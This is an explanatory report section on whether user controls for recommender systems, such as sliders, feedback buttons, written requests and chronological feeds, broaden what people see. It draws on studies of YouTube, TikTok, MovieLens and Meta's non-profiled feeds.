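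Trattner would like similar protection for everyone, possibly through the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the Commission is still preparing. He proposes that an explicit pause or removal last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it, even if they read a related article. He also wants users to be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the others. He would still let the system adapt a milder "show less" request to later behaviour, as long as the platform makes clear that the button works this way.

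## Does user control broaden what people see?

Giving people control over a recommender usually brings its recommendations closer to what they want, but doesn't reliably make the recommendations more varied. Most of the evidence comes from small studies, few of which measured variety. When researchers compared people who had sliders to adjust their recommendations with people who didn't, the two groups ended up with about equally varied news or films.

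### Sliders for political news

The most detailed results come from the news recommender with topic and stance sliders. Liu and colleagues tested it on 102 American voters recruited online between September and December 2021. Half could only vote articles up or down. The other half could also move the sliders, and the software took them to the slider page after every five articles they rated or after three down-votes in a row. The study therefore shows the effect of sliders that a system repeatedly puts in front of people. Each session ended after 30 rated articles and took about an hour.

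To measure political diversity, the researchers calculated the entropy of political stances among the 200 top-ranked articles and divided it by log 5, so that an even spread over the five stances scores 1. During the session, diversity fell by 0.16 with votes alone and by 0.17 with sliders, so the sliders did not prevent narrowing. Both drops are close to the difference between four equally common stances, which score 0.86, and three, which score 0.68.

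The averages don't show some differences between readers. For each measure, the researchers split participants into thirds by their starting score. Extremeness in the table is the articles' average distance from the political centre, on a scale of 0 to 2.

| Starting level | Diversity, votes only | Diversity, with sliders | Extremeness, votes only | Extremeness, with sliders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
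| Low | Little change | Little change | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Medium | −0.27 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.43 |
| High | −0.24 | −0.37 | −0.01 | −0.40 |
| Everyone | −0.16 | −0.17 | −0.08 | −0.20 |

Readers who began with moderately diverse news lost less diversity if they had sliders. Those who began with the most diverse news lost more if they had them, so the overall averages were almost the same with and without sliders.

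Readers given sliders moved towards the centre if their news started out fairly or very partisan, and away from it if their news started out moderate. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be looking for a preferred level of partisanship. If so, sliders make readers more alike in how extreme their news is, but not necessarily in what they read, since a reader at −1 and a reader at +1 are equally extreme and may have no articles in common.

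Moving to the centre can reduce diversity. Suppose a reader's 200 articles are split evenly between stances −2, −1 and 0, which gives an extremeness of 1 and a diversity of 0.68. If the reader asks for centrist coverage and gets 200 articles at 0, both figures drop to 0. The stance sliders make this likely because each one sets a single average for its topic. The researchers acknowledge that someone who wants both liberal and conservative articles about taxes cannot ask for them. The experiment tested control over topic and stance, but participants had no way to ask for variety.

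The differences between the two groups are statistically weak. The researchers made 16 comparisons, testing four measures for all readers and for each third of them. Six have p-values below 0.05, but the lowest is 0.022, which misses the threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers used to allow for multiple tests. The tests were also one-tailed, and an ordinary two-tailed test would raise the p-value for readers with moderately diverse news from 0.047 to about 0.09.

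Chance alone would produce p-values below 0.05 in only one or two of 16 comparisons, so the sliders probably had some effect. But each third contained only about 17 people per group, too few to establish who benefits. The evidence for the overall fall in diversity is stronger, with p-values of 0.001 or less in both groups.

The researchers also tested whether people noticed the narrowing. After the session, both groups agreed about equally that they had seen politically diverse articles. The researchers then showed the votes-only group a chart of the stances of the articles they had seen, and their agreement dropped sharply. People with sliders felt they had learnt more about how news recommenders work, but they enjoyed the experience less. They had spent an hour on a page showing the average stance of their news on every topic, yet still thought their news was diverse. A chart of past exposure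 seems to correct that impression better than an average does.

### Sliders for variety itself

*Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (Sun, Akella and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest test of whether people will choose variety. For six weeks in late 2022, the researchers randomly gave 1,859 active MovieLens users either the usual home page, one with an added row of deliberately broad recommendations, or one with such a row and a slider offering five levels of variety. They sorted all films into 24 clusters by the tags users gave them. The slider's lowest level drew on five clusters and its highest on all 24, as did the row without a slider.

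Neither the broad row nor the slider had a clear effect on the range of films people rated. Averaged over all participants, the score for how much those films differed from one another was 0.36 with the usual page, 0.36 with the broad row and 0.35 with the slider. People with the slider adjusted it less than once on average over the six weeks.

That null result is not strong evidence that variety controls can't work. Many participants rated only a handful of films during the experiment. The researchers had divided users by whether their rating histories were broad or narrow, but in the three months afterwards the "narrow" users rated more varied films than the "broad" ones, whichever page they had been given. A measure that reverses like this could easily miss a modest effect.

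One result suggested wider browsing. After the slider was removed, users with narrow histories who had been given the slider opened 2.4 different film pages per visit, compared with 1.7 for those who had kept the usual page (p = 0.047).

Participants seem to have liked variety slightly better when they didn't have to set it. After adjusting for other survey answers, Sun and colleagues found that people with the fixed broad row were more satisfied than people with the slider, although the unadjusted gap was at most about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The favourite slider position people reported averaged 3.2, close to the default of 3.

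Interviews before the experiment help explain this lack of enthusiasm. Of 16 users who discussed whether MovieLens had ever pigeonholed them, 12 said it had. But of the ten who gave an opinion about being pigeonholed, six were neutral, because narrow recommendations are useful when someone wants to choose something familiar quickly.

In a live trial from early 2026, Slokom and Bellogin (2026, *Beyond Centralization*) let users of a film recommender choose between standard personalisation and a mode in which 60% of the list came from a variety of genres. The recommender trains on each user's own device and shares only updates to the model. Over 53 days, users clicked on 65.37% of standard recommendations and 62.07% of the more varied ones, and changed their settings 248 times.

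The data don't firmly support the researchers' conclusion that people prefer personalisation when they have a choice. Only 22 people took part, and they decided for themselves when to switch modes, so the two click rates may reflect different people or different moods. Even if the 1,867 logged recommendations were split evenly between the modes, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in seven, before allowing for the small number of people. The settings changes also included things like display options.

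The small gap is arguably the more interesting result. A list made up mostly of deliberately varied genres got almost as many clicks as a fully personalised one, at least from people who had chosen to see the varied list.

Recommender systems can produce more varied lists on request. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) describes a recommender with an exploration setting, tested on recorded data rather than live users. For people with long histories, turning exploration on lowered the average similarity of items in a list from 0.34 to 0.26 and raised a measure of unexpectedness from 0.67 to 0.73. The lists were less relevant than those of ordinary collaborative filtering. Such a setting may therefore do little to broaden what people see if they don't use it or dislike losing relevance for variety.

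### Choosing more popular films

Some controls let people choose to be more like everyone else. In a 2015 experiment by Harper and colleagues, MovieLens users could adjust how much a film's popularity or recency counted in their recommendations. GroupLens' *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations* reports that users said the adjusted lists fitted their preferences better and were more help in finding something to watch. Their preferred settings varied widely, but most wanted more popular films and a minority wanted more obscure ones.

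Giving popularity more weight makes a person's list more like everyone else's, as with the share of popular posts on MySky. If most people do this, their lists will probably overlap more, even though each person is happier with the result.

People also do not choose between whole algorithms on the basis of variety alone. In *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues (2015) let MovieLens users pick the algorithm behind their recommendations. The algorithms produced measurably different lists, but those differences did not directly predict which algorithm a user chose.

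### Stating intentions in advance

People can also state what they want before a recommender starts, rather than correcting it later with sliders. In *How Intention Informed Recommendations Modulate Choices*, Yang, Sobolev and colleagues (2019) recruited 105 students in New York to use a podcast app for four weeks, and 99 finished. At the start, every student chose one to eight topics they wanted to listen to, then subscribed to up to ten podcasts from a list.

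For half of the students, the list put the most popular podcasts first, regardless of their answers. For the other half, each podcast's score was the number of its topics that the student had chosen, plus one if its main topic was among them. If a student chose health and education, a podcast mainly about health that also covered education scored 3, while a comedy podcast with a health tag scored 1, however popular it was.

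The intention-based list raised the on-topic share of the students' first subscriptions by 72.1%. Over the next four weeks, without the list, the on-topic share was still 36.5% higher for new subscriptions and 24.9% higher for listening time. Total listening time did not differ significantly, so a platform that tracked only engagement would have missed the change.

The intention-based list also reduced convergence at first. Students who saw the popularity list mostly subscribed to the same few podcasts, while subscriptions from the intention-based list were spread over many more. This difference disappeared once students used the app freely.

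Stating intentions did not lead students to explore more, but seeing other podcasts on the app's home page did. The researchers controlled this page in a second part of the experiment. Half of the students in each group saw only new episodes from podcasts they subscribed to, while the rest also saw five other podcasts chosen by matrix factorisation. The mixed page raised the share of listening time that went to podcasts outside a student's subscriptions by 127.5%. An unfamiliar podcast may still cover a familiar topic, so this shows that students tried new sources, but not necessarily new subjects.

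### Written instructions

Written requests can express preferences that no slider covers. In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested a system that lets users type requests such as a mood or a comparison with another film. They had a language model judge in advance how well sample films would satisfy a wide range of requests, then trained a two-network model to imitate its judgements. The system can then compare a new request with every film using dot products, so the request affects which films it retrieves as well as how it ranks them.

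Researchers first tested how far requests could move someone's recommendations. They picked pairs of MovieLens users and had a language model play the first user, trying to make that person's list resemble the second person's. Genre and decade filters closed much of the gap between the lists, and adding written requests closed roughly 30% to 45% of what remained. In principle, people can use written requests to get well away from what their history suggests, but unlike real people, the simulated user knew exactly which list to aim for.

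The researchers then recruited 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, who spent eight minutes with filters alone and eight minutes with filters and written requests, in varying order.

| | Filters only | Filters and written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Sense of control (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
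| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked as interesting | 14% | 16% |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. The fall in films people had already watched suggests that they were reaching less familiar parts of the catalogue, and several said so. But the study did not measure variety, and a request for "movies like Dune" could return ten unfamiliar films that are all alike. The system also put 99.5% of the weight on the written request and almost none on engagement, so the results may not apply to a platform that gives requests little weight. Carroll, Foote and colleagues did not cover requests about a whole list, such as half of one kind and half of another, which would let people ask for variety directly.

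Newer work on social feeds has focused on helping people say what they want. *Bonsai* (2025) used interviews with 15 people to study a system that builds feeds from written intentions. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that people often fail to foresee gaps when they describe a feed. In an online study on Bluesky, participants significantly preferred feeds based on an interactive interview to those based on their own descriptions.

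An interview of this kind could ask how much variety someone wants, which people may not think to mention when they write a description. But both projects are about whether people get the feed they intend. Whether written instructions broaden feeds over weeks of ordinary use is still an open question.

### Switching the ranking off

A chronological feed is the bluntest control most platforms offer. In the largest test of one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed around the 2020 election (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*).

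According to the summary by IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, the change led Facebook users to see more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, and less uncivil content. Users of both platforms saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and they spent substantially less time on the platforms. It isn't obvious that most users would consider the more politically mixed feed better.

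The researchers assigned the feed to participants, so the experiment measured a chronological feed's effect on the average volunteer rather than on people who would choose one. The effect on breadth also depends on which default feed it replaces. Facebook's default feed in 2020 drew heavily on friends and followed pages. X's default feed adds many posts by accounts the user doesn't follow, so switching it off removes a source of unfamiliar material. But switching it off also restores posts by traditional news media, which Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm demotes.

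Experiments on individuals miss some effects of ranking. Milli and colleagues point out that an algorithm may also change what people post, and switching it off for a few users can't reveal that. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a whole online debate. It argues that some effects are visible only at the level of the whole system, including one found in the model: a chronological feed consistently reduced segregation, the extent to which the debate splits into groups that engage mainly with their own members. If that is right, one person switching feeds would achieve little, and a platform would have to change the default to get the benefit.

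### Variety set by the designer

Designers can also build variety into the ranking without asking anyone. One influential method is calibrated recommendation, which Harald Steck of Netflix proposed in 2018, and which Liu and colleagues cite as a basis for their own two-part score. It aims to give each user a list with the same mix of genres as their history. The system picks the list that maximises

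(1 − λ) × (sum of scores) − λ × C

where C = Σ p(g) log[p(g) / q(g)]. Here p(g) is genre g's share of the user's history, q(g) is its share of the list, and C is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match and grows as they differ. To avoid dividing by zero when a genre is missing from the list, the method mixes a little of p into q.

The earlier viewer wants a comedy on 70% of evenings and a documentary on 30%. Each comedy scores 0.7 and each documentary 0.3. With natural logarithms and 1% of p mixed into q, the best ten-item list changes with λ as follows.

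| λ | Sum of scores | Best list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | Ten comedies |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | Nine comedies, one documentary |
| 0.9 | 6.2 | Eight comedies, two documentaries |
| 0.95 | 5.8 | Seven comedies, three documentaries |

The first documentary is easily added to the list because leaving out a genre entirely carries a heavy penalty. Adding a third takes much more pressure towards the target mix, since a list with two documentaries and eight other items is already close to it.

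Calibration keeps a person's main interests from crowding out their lesser ones. It doesn't introduce anything new, because it leaves out any genre missing from the person's history. If earlier recommendations have narrowed that history, calibration preserves the narrower mix. A user who could edit the target mix, say to 60% comedy, 30% documentary and 10% something unfamiliar, would remove both limits. The topic sliders in the news study worked roughly like this, except that users couldn't set the spread of opinions within a topic.

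One clear advantage of imposed variety is that it reaches people who never change a setting. The Facebook experiment in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. From late September to late December 2020, such sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. That is about a third less, with no effort from the users. The posts that filled the space did not necessarily come from sources with opposing politics, since they could have been politically neutral.

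What people see can change much more than what they respond to. In the short-video tests by Su and colleagues, added exploration raised the number of topics users responded to by just over 1%. In the MovieLens experiment, the fixed broad row had no more effect than the slider on the range of films people rated.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 social media users, recruited between July and October 2024, to their platform's normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. One alternative replaced political and social posts with more diverse ones, and another favoured posts that challenge political stereotypes. Four of the five aimed to reduce polarisation, so the trial mainly tests whether variety improves political attitudes. No group could choose its own ranking, so the MovieLens experiment is the only direct comparison here of chosen and imposed variety.

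### Who ends up with a broader feed?

Average breadth is a poor measure of whether control helps users. Suppose one person sees three genres and wants six, while another sees six and wants three. If a slider gives both what they want, both are better off, but the average stays at 4.5. This does not reduce homogenisation, however, and if both choose the same popular genres, their feeds may overlap more than before.

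Control is therefore likely to broaden feeds mainly for people who feel confined and want something different, such as film enthusiasts asking Letterboxd-style questions and perhaps the MovieLens users with narrow histories who went on to open more film pages. People who are content with a narrow feed will keep it or narrow it further, as many readers of political news did. The most consistent benefit is that recommendations fit users better, but the evidence comes largely from students, volunteers and keen users of film sites, who are probably more willing than most to spend time on settings. Satisfaction depends on the effort involved. It rose with written requests, while the news sliders seem to have made the experience less enjoyable.

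User control and imposed variety may work best together. In the podcast study, the home page with unfamiliar podcasts chosen by the researchers raised satisfaction among students whose first subscriptions came from the intention-based list, but lowered it among those who started from the popularity list. Yang and colleagues suggest that recommendations based on what people said they wanted were easier to understand and trust.

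## Why do controls fail or go unused?

A control can fail because using it barely changes the recommendations, or because few people use it. The two main studies of YouTube's feedback buttons seem to disagree about how much the buttons change recommendations, mostly because one followed ordinary users and the other used automated accounts.

### Two tests of YouTube's buttons

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022) reports the larger study. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, recruited 22,722 volunteers to install a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos and recommendations. It randomly assigned the volunteers to groups. In four of them, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals, such as "Not interested". In the control group, pressing it sent nothing, which showed what YouTube would have recommended without the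 feedback.

Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos. Each pair contained a video someone had rejected and one that YouTube later recommended to them, and it counted as a bad recommendation if the two were too similar. An early version of Mozilla's software had selected the pairs, so the results can be used to compare the groups but not to estimate how common bad recommendations are overall.

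In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) ran 140 automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics or criticism of religion, then tried up to 40 times to remove the topic from its recommendations, using the same method each time. The researchers counted how many of the top ten recommendations were about the topic before and after these attempts.

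| Button | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the home page (Liu, Wu and Resnick) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike, on a video already watched | 12% | 45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

In Mozilla's study, "Dislike" covered any video the volunteer rejected. The two studies had similar results for "Don't recommend channel", but "Not interested" was the weakest button in one and the strongest in the other.

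Repetition probably explains much of the gap. The automated accounts repeatedly rejected one topic and watched nothing in between. Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever they disliked and kept using YouTube, perhaps sometimes watching videos like the ones they had rejected. They could also use YouTube's own buttons, even in the control group, which would make the measured effects smaller.

The studies also covered different parts of the site. The 88% applies only to the home page. Liu, Wu and Resnick found no significant effect from any button in the list beside a playing video. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the detailed account of its experiment, covers both places and also reports that the buttons worked less well beside a video. Mozilla suggests that YouTube may give feedback less weight there because the current video already shows what the viewer might want next.

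The automated test shows what persistent use of a button can achieve, while Mozilla's figures are a better guide to what people experience. But the automated test used only five accounts per method and topic, so each result for a topic comes from just 50 recommendations.

"Don't recommend channel" did not always remove a channel from recommendations. Among Mozilla's volunteers, it cut the rejected channel's share of later recommendations from about 0.4% to 0.1%. In the automated test, the blocked channels almost disappeared, but other channels on the same topic still supplied 16% to 24% of home-page recommendations.

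### One press among thousands of signals

The median user in a dataset from the Chinese video service Kuaishou watched 4,623 videos during the collection period, according to *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025). Each viewing gives the system some evidence of what the person likes, so a single press of a button can have little influence.

Suppose a system estimates a user's interest in cooking at 75%. It moves the estimate 5% of the way towards 100% each time the user watches a cooking video, and 5% of the way towards 0% each time they press "not interested". One press lowers the estimate to 71%, a change the user may not notice. Forty presses in a row lower it to about 10%. If the user then watches 12 cooking videos, the estimate rises back above 50%.

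Even if a platform gives a button press more weight than a view, as X does, it must decide what to do when the user's later behaviour contradicts the press. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how TikTok handles this. They ran automated accounts in the mobile app and copied them by replaying their viewing histories to TikTok's servers. The researchers could then make accounts with the same history behave differently and compare what TikTok showed them.

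In a first test, the researchers copied an account that had watched many cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for copies that kept watching it, 16% for copies that skipped it and 4.75% for copies that marked it "Not interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an account with no viewing history.

The main experiment had five runs for each of three topics. After 200 videos of skipping or pressing "Not interested", some accounts went back to watching the topic while others kept rejecting it. The researchers counted a relapse when the account that went back got significantly more videos on the topic than the one that kept rejecting it.

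| Topic | "Not interested" worked better than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026) reports that unwanted topics can reappear within minutes after a user stops pressing the "Not Interested" button. But the accounts where this happened had also started watching the topic again, so the experiment does not show what happens when a user stops pressing the button and skips such videos. TikTok had not responded to the findings when the article appeared in June.

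Whether a relapse is a fault depends on why the person started watching again. Someone who has rediscovered cooking would want the system to adapt, but someone trying to stop gambling might watch a betting video on impulse and still want the earlier instruction to hold. The system records the same behaviour in both cases, so it can't tell them apart unless users can say how long an instruction should last.

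Kaplan and colleagues note that their accounts had only one interest and rejected it more persistently than most people would. Such audits also date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests after three years and found the situation had changed significantly. Small changes in how the accounts behaved also affected the results.

### Items that no rating can reach

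Sometimes no amount of feedback will get an item recommended. *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) calls an item reachable for a user if the user could get it recommended by changing their ratings in ways the service allows. The paper studies recommenders that score items with a dot product, like the one in the first section.

Suppose a model describes films with two numbers, one for comedy and one for drama. A comedy is at (1, 0), a drama at (0, 1) and a comedy-drama at (0.5, 0.5). The system recommends the film with the highest score.

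| User's vector | Comedy | Drama | Comedy-drama |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.2, 0.7) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The comedy-drama's score is always the average of the other two scores, and an average can't be higher than both. The film can therefore tie for first place but never rank first alone, even for someone who likes comedy-dramas best. Dean and colleagues prove more generally that a system recommending one item at a time can only ever recommend items at the corners of the smallest convex shape that contains all the item vectors.

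A longer list helps, because the comedy-drama comes second for the first and third users. Longer vectors also help. If the model adds a third number for films that mix genres, the comedy-drama could be at (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), and the third number for the other two films would be 0. For a user at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the comedy-drama then scores 0.8 and the other two films score 0.5 each.

Dean and colleagues found the same pattern with 10,681 films from MovieLens. Using vectors of 16 numbers, they could confirm only about 60% of the films as reachable by people who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 numbers, they could confirm about 99%. Their test can miss some reachable films, so the true shares may be higher. The films that failed the test tended to have fewer and lower ratings, so the feedback loop could keep them out of reach.

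Longer vectors also require more from the user. Even if every film is reachable by somebody, the researchers' proof doesn't guarantee that a particular user can reach them all unless that user can change at least as many sufficiently different ratings as the vector has numbers, which means at least 512 ratings for a model with 512 numbers. When users could respond to only five new films, the smaller models gave them more control.

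Users could also reach slightly more films by rating five random ones than by rating the five with the highest predicted scores, so exploration may give users more ways to steer the recommender. Search and written requests can get around the limit altogether if the system uses them to find items directly.

### Why few people press the buttons

Many people don't know that the buttons exist. Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed 300 US YouTube users and weighted the answers to represent the country's adult users of the site. The usage column covers people who knew about the button and had received unwanted recommendations. Those who had used it also rated how well it worked.

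| Button | Aware of it | Have used it on unwanted recommendations | Effectiveness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| Not interested | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Remove from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| Don't recommend channel | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

People knew most about the button they considered least effective and least about the one they considered most effective. Their ratings put the buttons in almost the same order as Mozilla's experiment, which is further evidence that Mozilla's results are closer to ordinary experience than the automated test's results.

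Records of actual behaviour suggest lower use. In the Kuaishou data, only about 29% of users pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" on even one video. The figure doesn't show how many of the rest were content, didn't know about the buttons or thought pressing them was pointless.

Controls go unused partly because they take effort to use. On TikTok, people have to hold down on a video or open the "Share" menu to find "Not interested". When Mozilla studied YouTube, giving feedback on a recommendation took at least two clicks, while a button Mozilla added took one. Volunteers with the extra button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for a group without it, but people varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Among volunteers who gave feedback 50 times or fewer, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant.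 Even the lower rates are probably well above normal, since these people had installed an extension to study unwanted recommendations.

### A choice that did not last

Changing a default takes little effort unless the service keeps changing it back. In 2025, Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, took Meta to court over the non-profiled feeds that EU law requires Facebook and Instagram to offer. It complained that Meta hid the option behind a logo and that people who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages (Bits of Freedom, 2025).

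Meta's apps returned to the feed based on profiling each time the user closed them, according to a 2026 summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, part of the Council of Europe. Someone who opened Instagram ten times a day would have had to switch feeds 3,650 times a year to avoid it.

The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta in preliminary proceedings on 2 October 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that Meta had to make the non-profiled option easy to reach for the home page, Reels and comments, and had to keep it selected when users moved around the app or reopened it. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The order covered only users in the Netherlands.

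Meta said it would appeal and that it had already made substantial changes (Agence Europe, *Dutch courts require Meta to offer a news feed*). A judge then allowed it a limited delay (EDRi, *Judge grants Meta limited postponement in Bits of Freedom lawsuit*). Meta changed its interface for Dutch users in January 2026 (DSA Observatory, *Ineffective by design*, 2026).

On appeal, Meta asked the judges to annul the ruling and dismiss the claims (Amsterdam Court of Appeal, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). On 10 March 2026 the court again found for the campaigners, and Bits of Freedom (2026) said users would keep the choice they had gained. The court also raised the maximum penalty to €10 million, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds*.

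The ruling could show why people stay with profiled feeds. If many more Dutch users kept the non-profiled option after January 2026 than before, and its use in other countries stayed flat, the old design was a major obstacle. If hardly anyone switched, most people either prefer the profiled feed or don't care enough to change it.

### Sliders that do nothing

A control can also please people even if it doesn't work. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a Twitter feed with a slider that was labelled as a popularity control. Even when the slider only shuffled the posts, people who had it were about one point more satisfied, on a seven-point scale, than people with no slider. The people with the slider also readily explained posts that didn't match its setting.

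A larger study that Vaccaro co-wrote, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), found a much weaker effect. In it, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for one minute. Some had a working slider, some had a slider that selected posts at random, and others had none. Offering a slider raised satisfaction by an estimated 0.13 points on the same scale.

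One reason for the small average effect is that only about 30% of people who had a slider used it. Those who used the fake slider were slightly more likely to feel in control, with the estimated probability rising from 8% to 12%, and feeling in control was linked to greater satisfaction. In follow-up tests with regular Twitter users, 60% to 67% used the setting, but the effect on satisfaction was still small.

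The working slider did not clearly make people feel more in control than the fake one did, so feeling in control is weak evidence that a control works. Some of the small studies of sliders and written requests relied largely on ratings of that feeling, though the Letterboxd study also measured changes in the recommendations.

### Steering without a button

People who don't trust the controls, or don't know about them, can still influence a recommender by changing what they watch, skip or like. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues call this strategization in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024). A naive user does whatever is most enjoyable now, while a strategic user also considers how the system will react.

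Suppose a user would get 5 units of enjoyment from a cat video, but expects that if they watch it, the next ten recommendations will be cat videos worth 1 unit each. If they skip it, the next ten will be worth 2 units each. Watching gives 5 + 10 = 15 units and skipping gives 0 + 20 = 20, so a strategic user skips a video they would have enjoyed.

To test whether people behave this way, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 participants. They told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's musical preferences. After a warm-up session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the system learnt what they liked, then listened again. The participants' actions didn't affect which songs the player chose, so any difference between groups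 had to come from what people believed about the system.

Participants who read that the system mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time. On almost every measure, people who expected recommendations also behaved differently from those who didn't. The researchers argue that this rules out a wish to please them as the main explanation.

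In a follow-up survey, nearly half of the participants said they changed their behaviour on real services to influence what was recommended to them. Some ignored things they liked so as not to get too much of them. Others browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods. These methods need no help from the platform, but they take effort and can mean giving up something enjoyable.

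Skipping songs to avoid getting more of the same also distorts the training data. Suppose 60 of 100 people shown a song would enjoy playing it, but 20 of those skip it for this reason. The platform records a play rate of 40%, which accurately reflects what people did but understates how many wanted to hear the song. If the platform trains one model for everyone, the song's score may also fall for people who never skip songs for this reason.

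The error can be hard to find because people's behaviour depends partly on what they believe about the current algorithm. If the platform introduced a recommender that didn't overreact to a single play, those 20 people might start playing the song. This change wouldn't show up in data collected under the old system, so a test on that data could underestimate the new recommender.

Strategic behaviour might also affect how much people's feeds differ. Cen and colleagues cite theoretical work by Haupt and colleagues (2023), in which users exaggerate how their tastes differ from other groups' so that the system will recognise them, and minorities are particularly affected. A jazz fan who also likes pop might avoid playing any pop. That could protect the fan from convergence on the majority's favourites while narrowing the range of music they hear.
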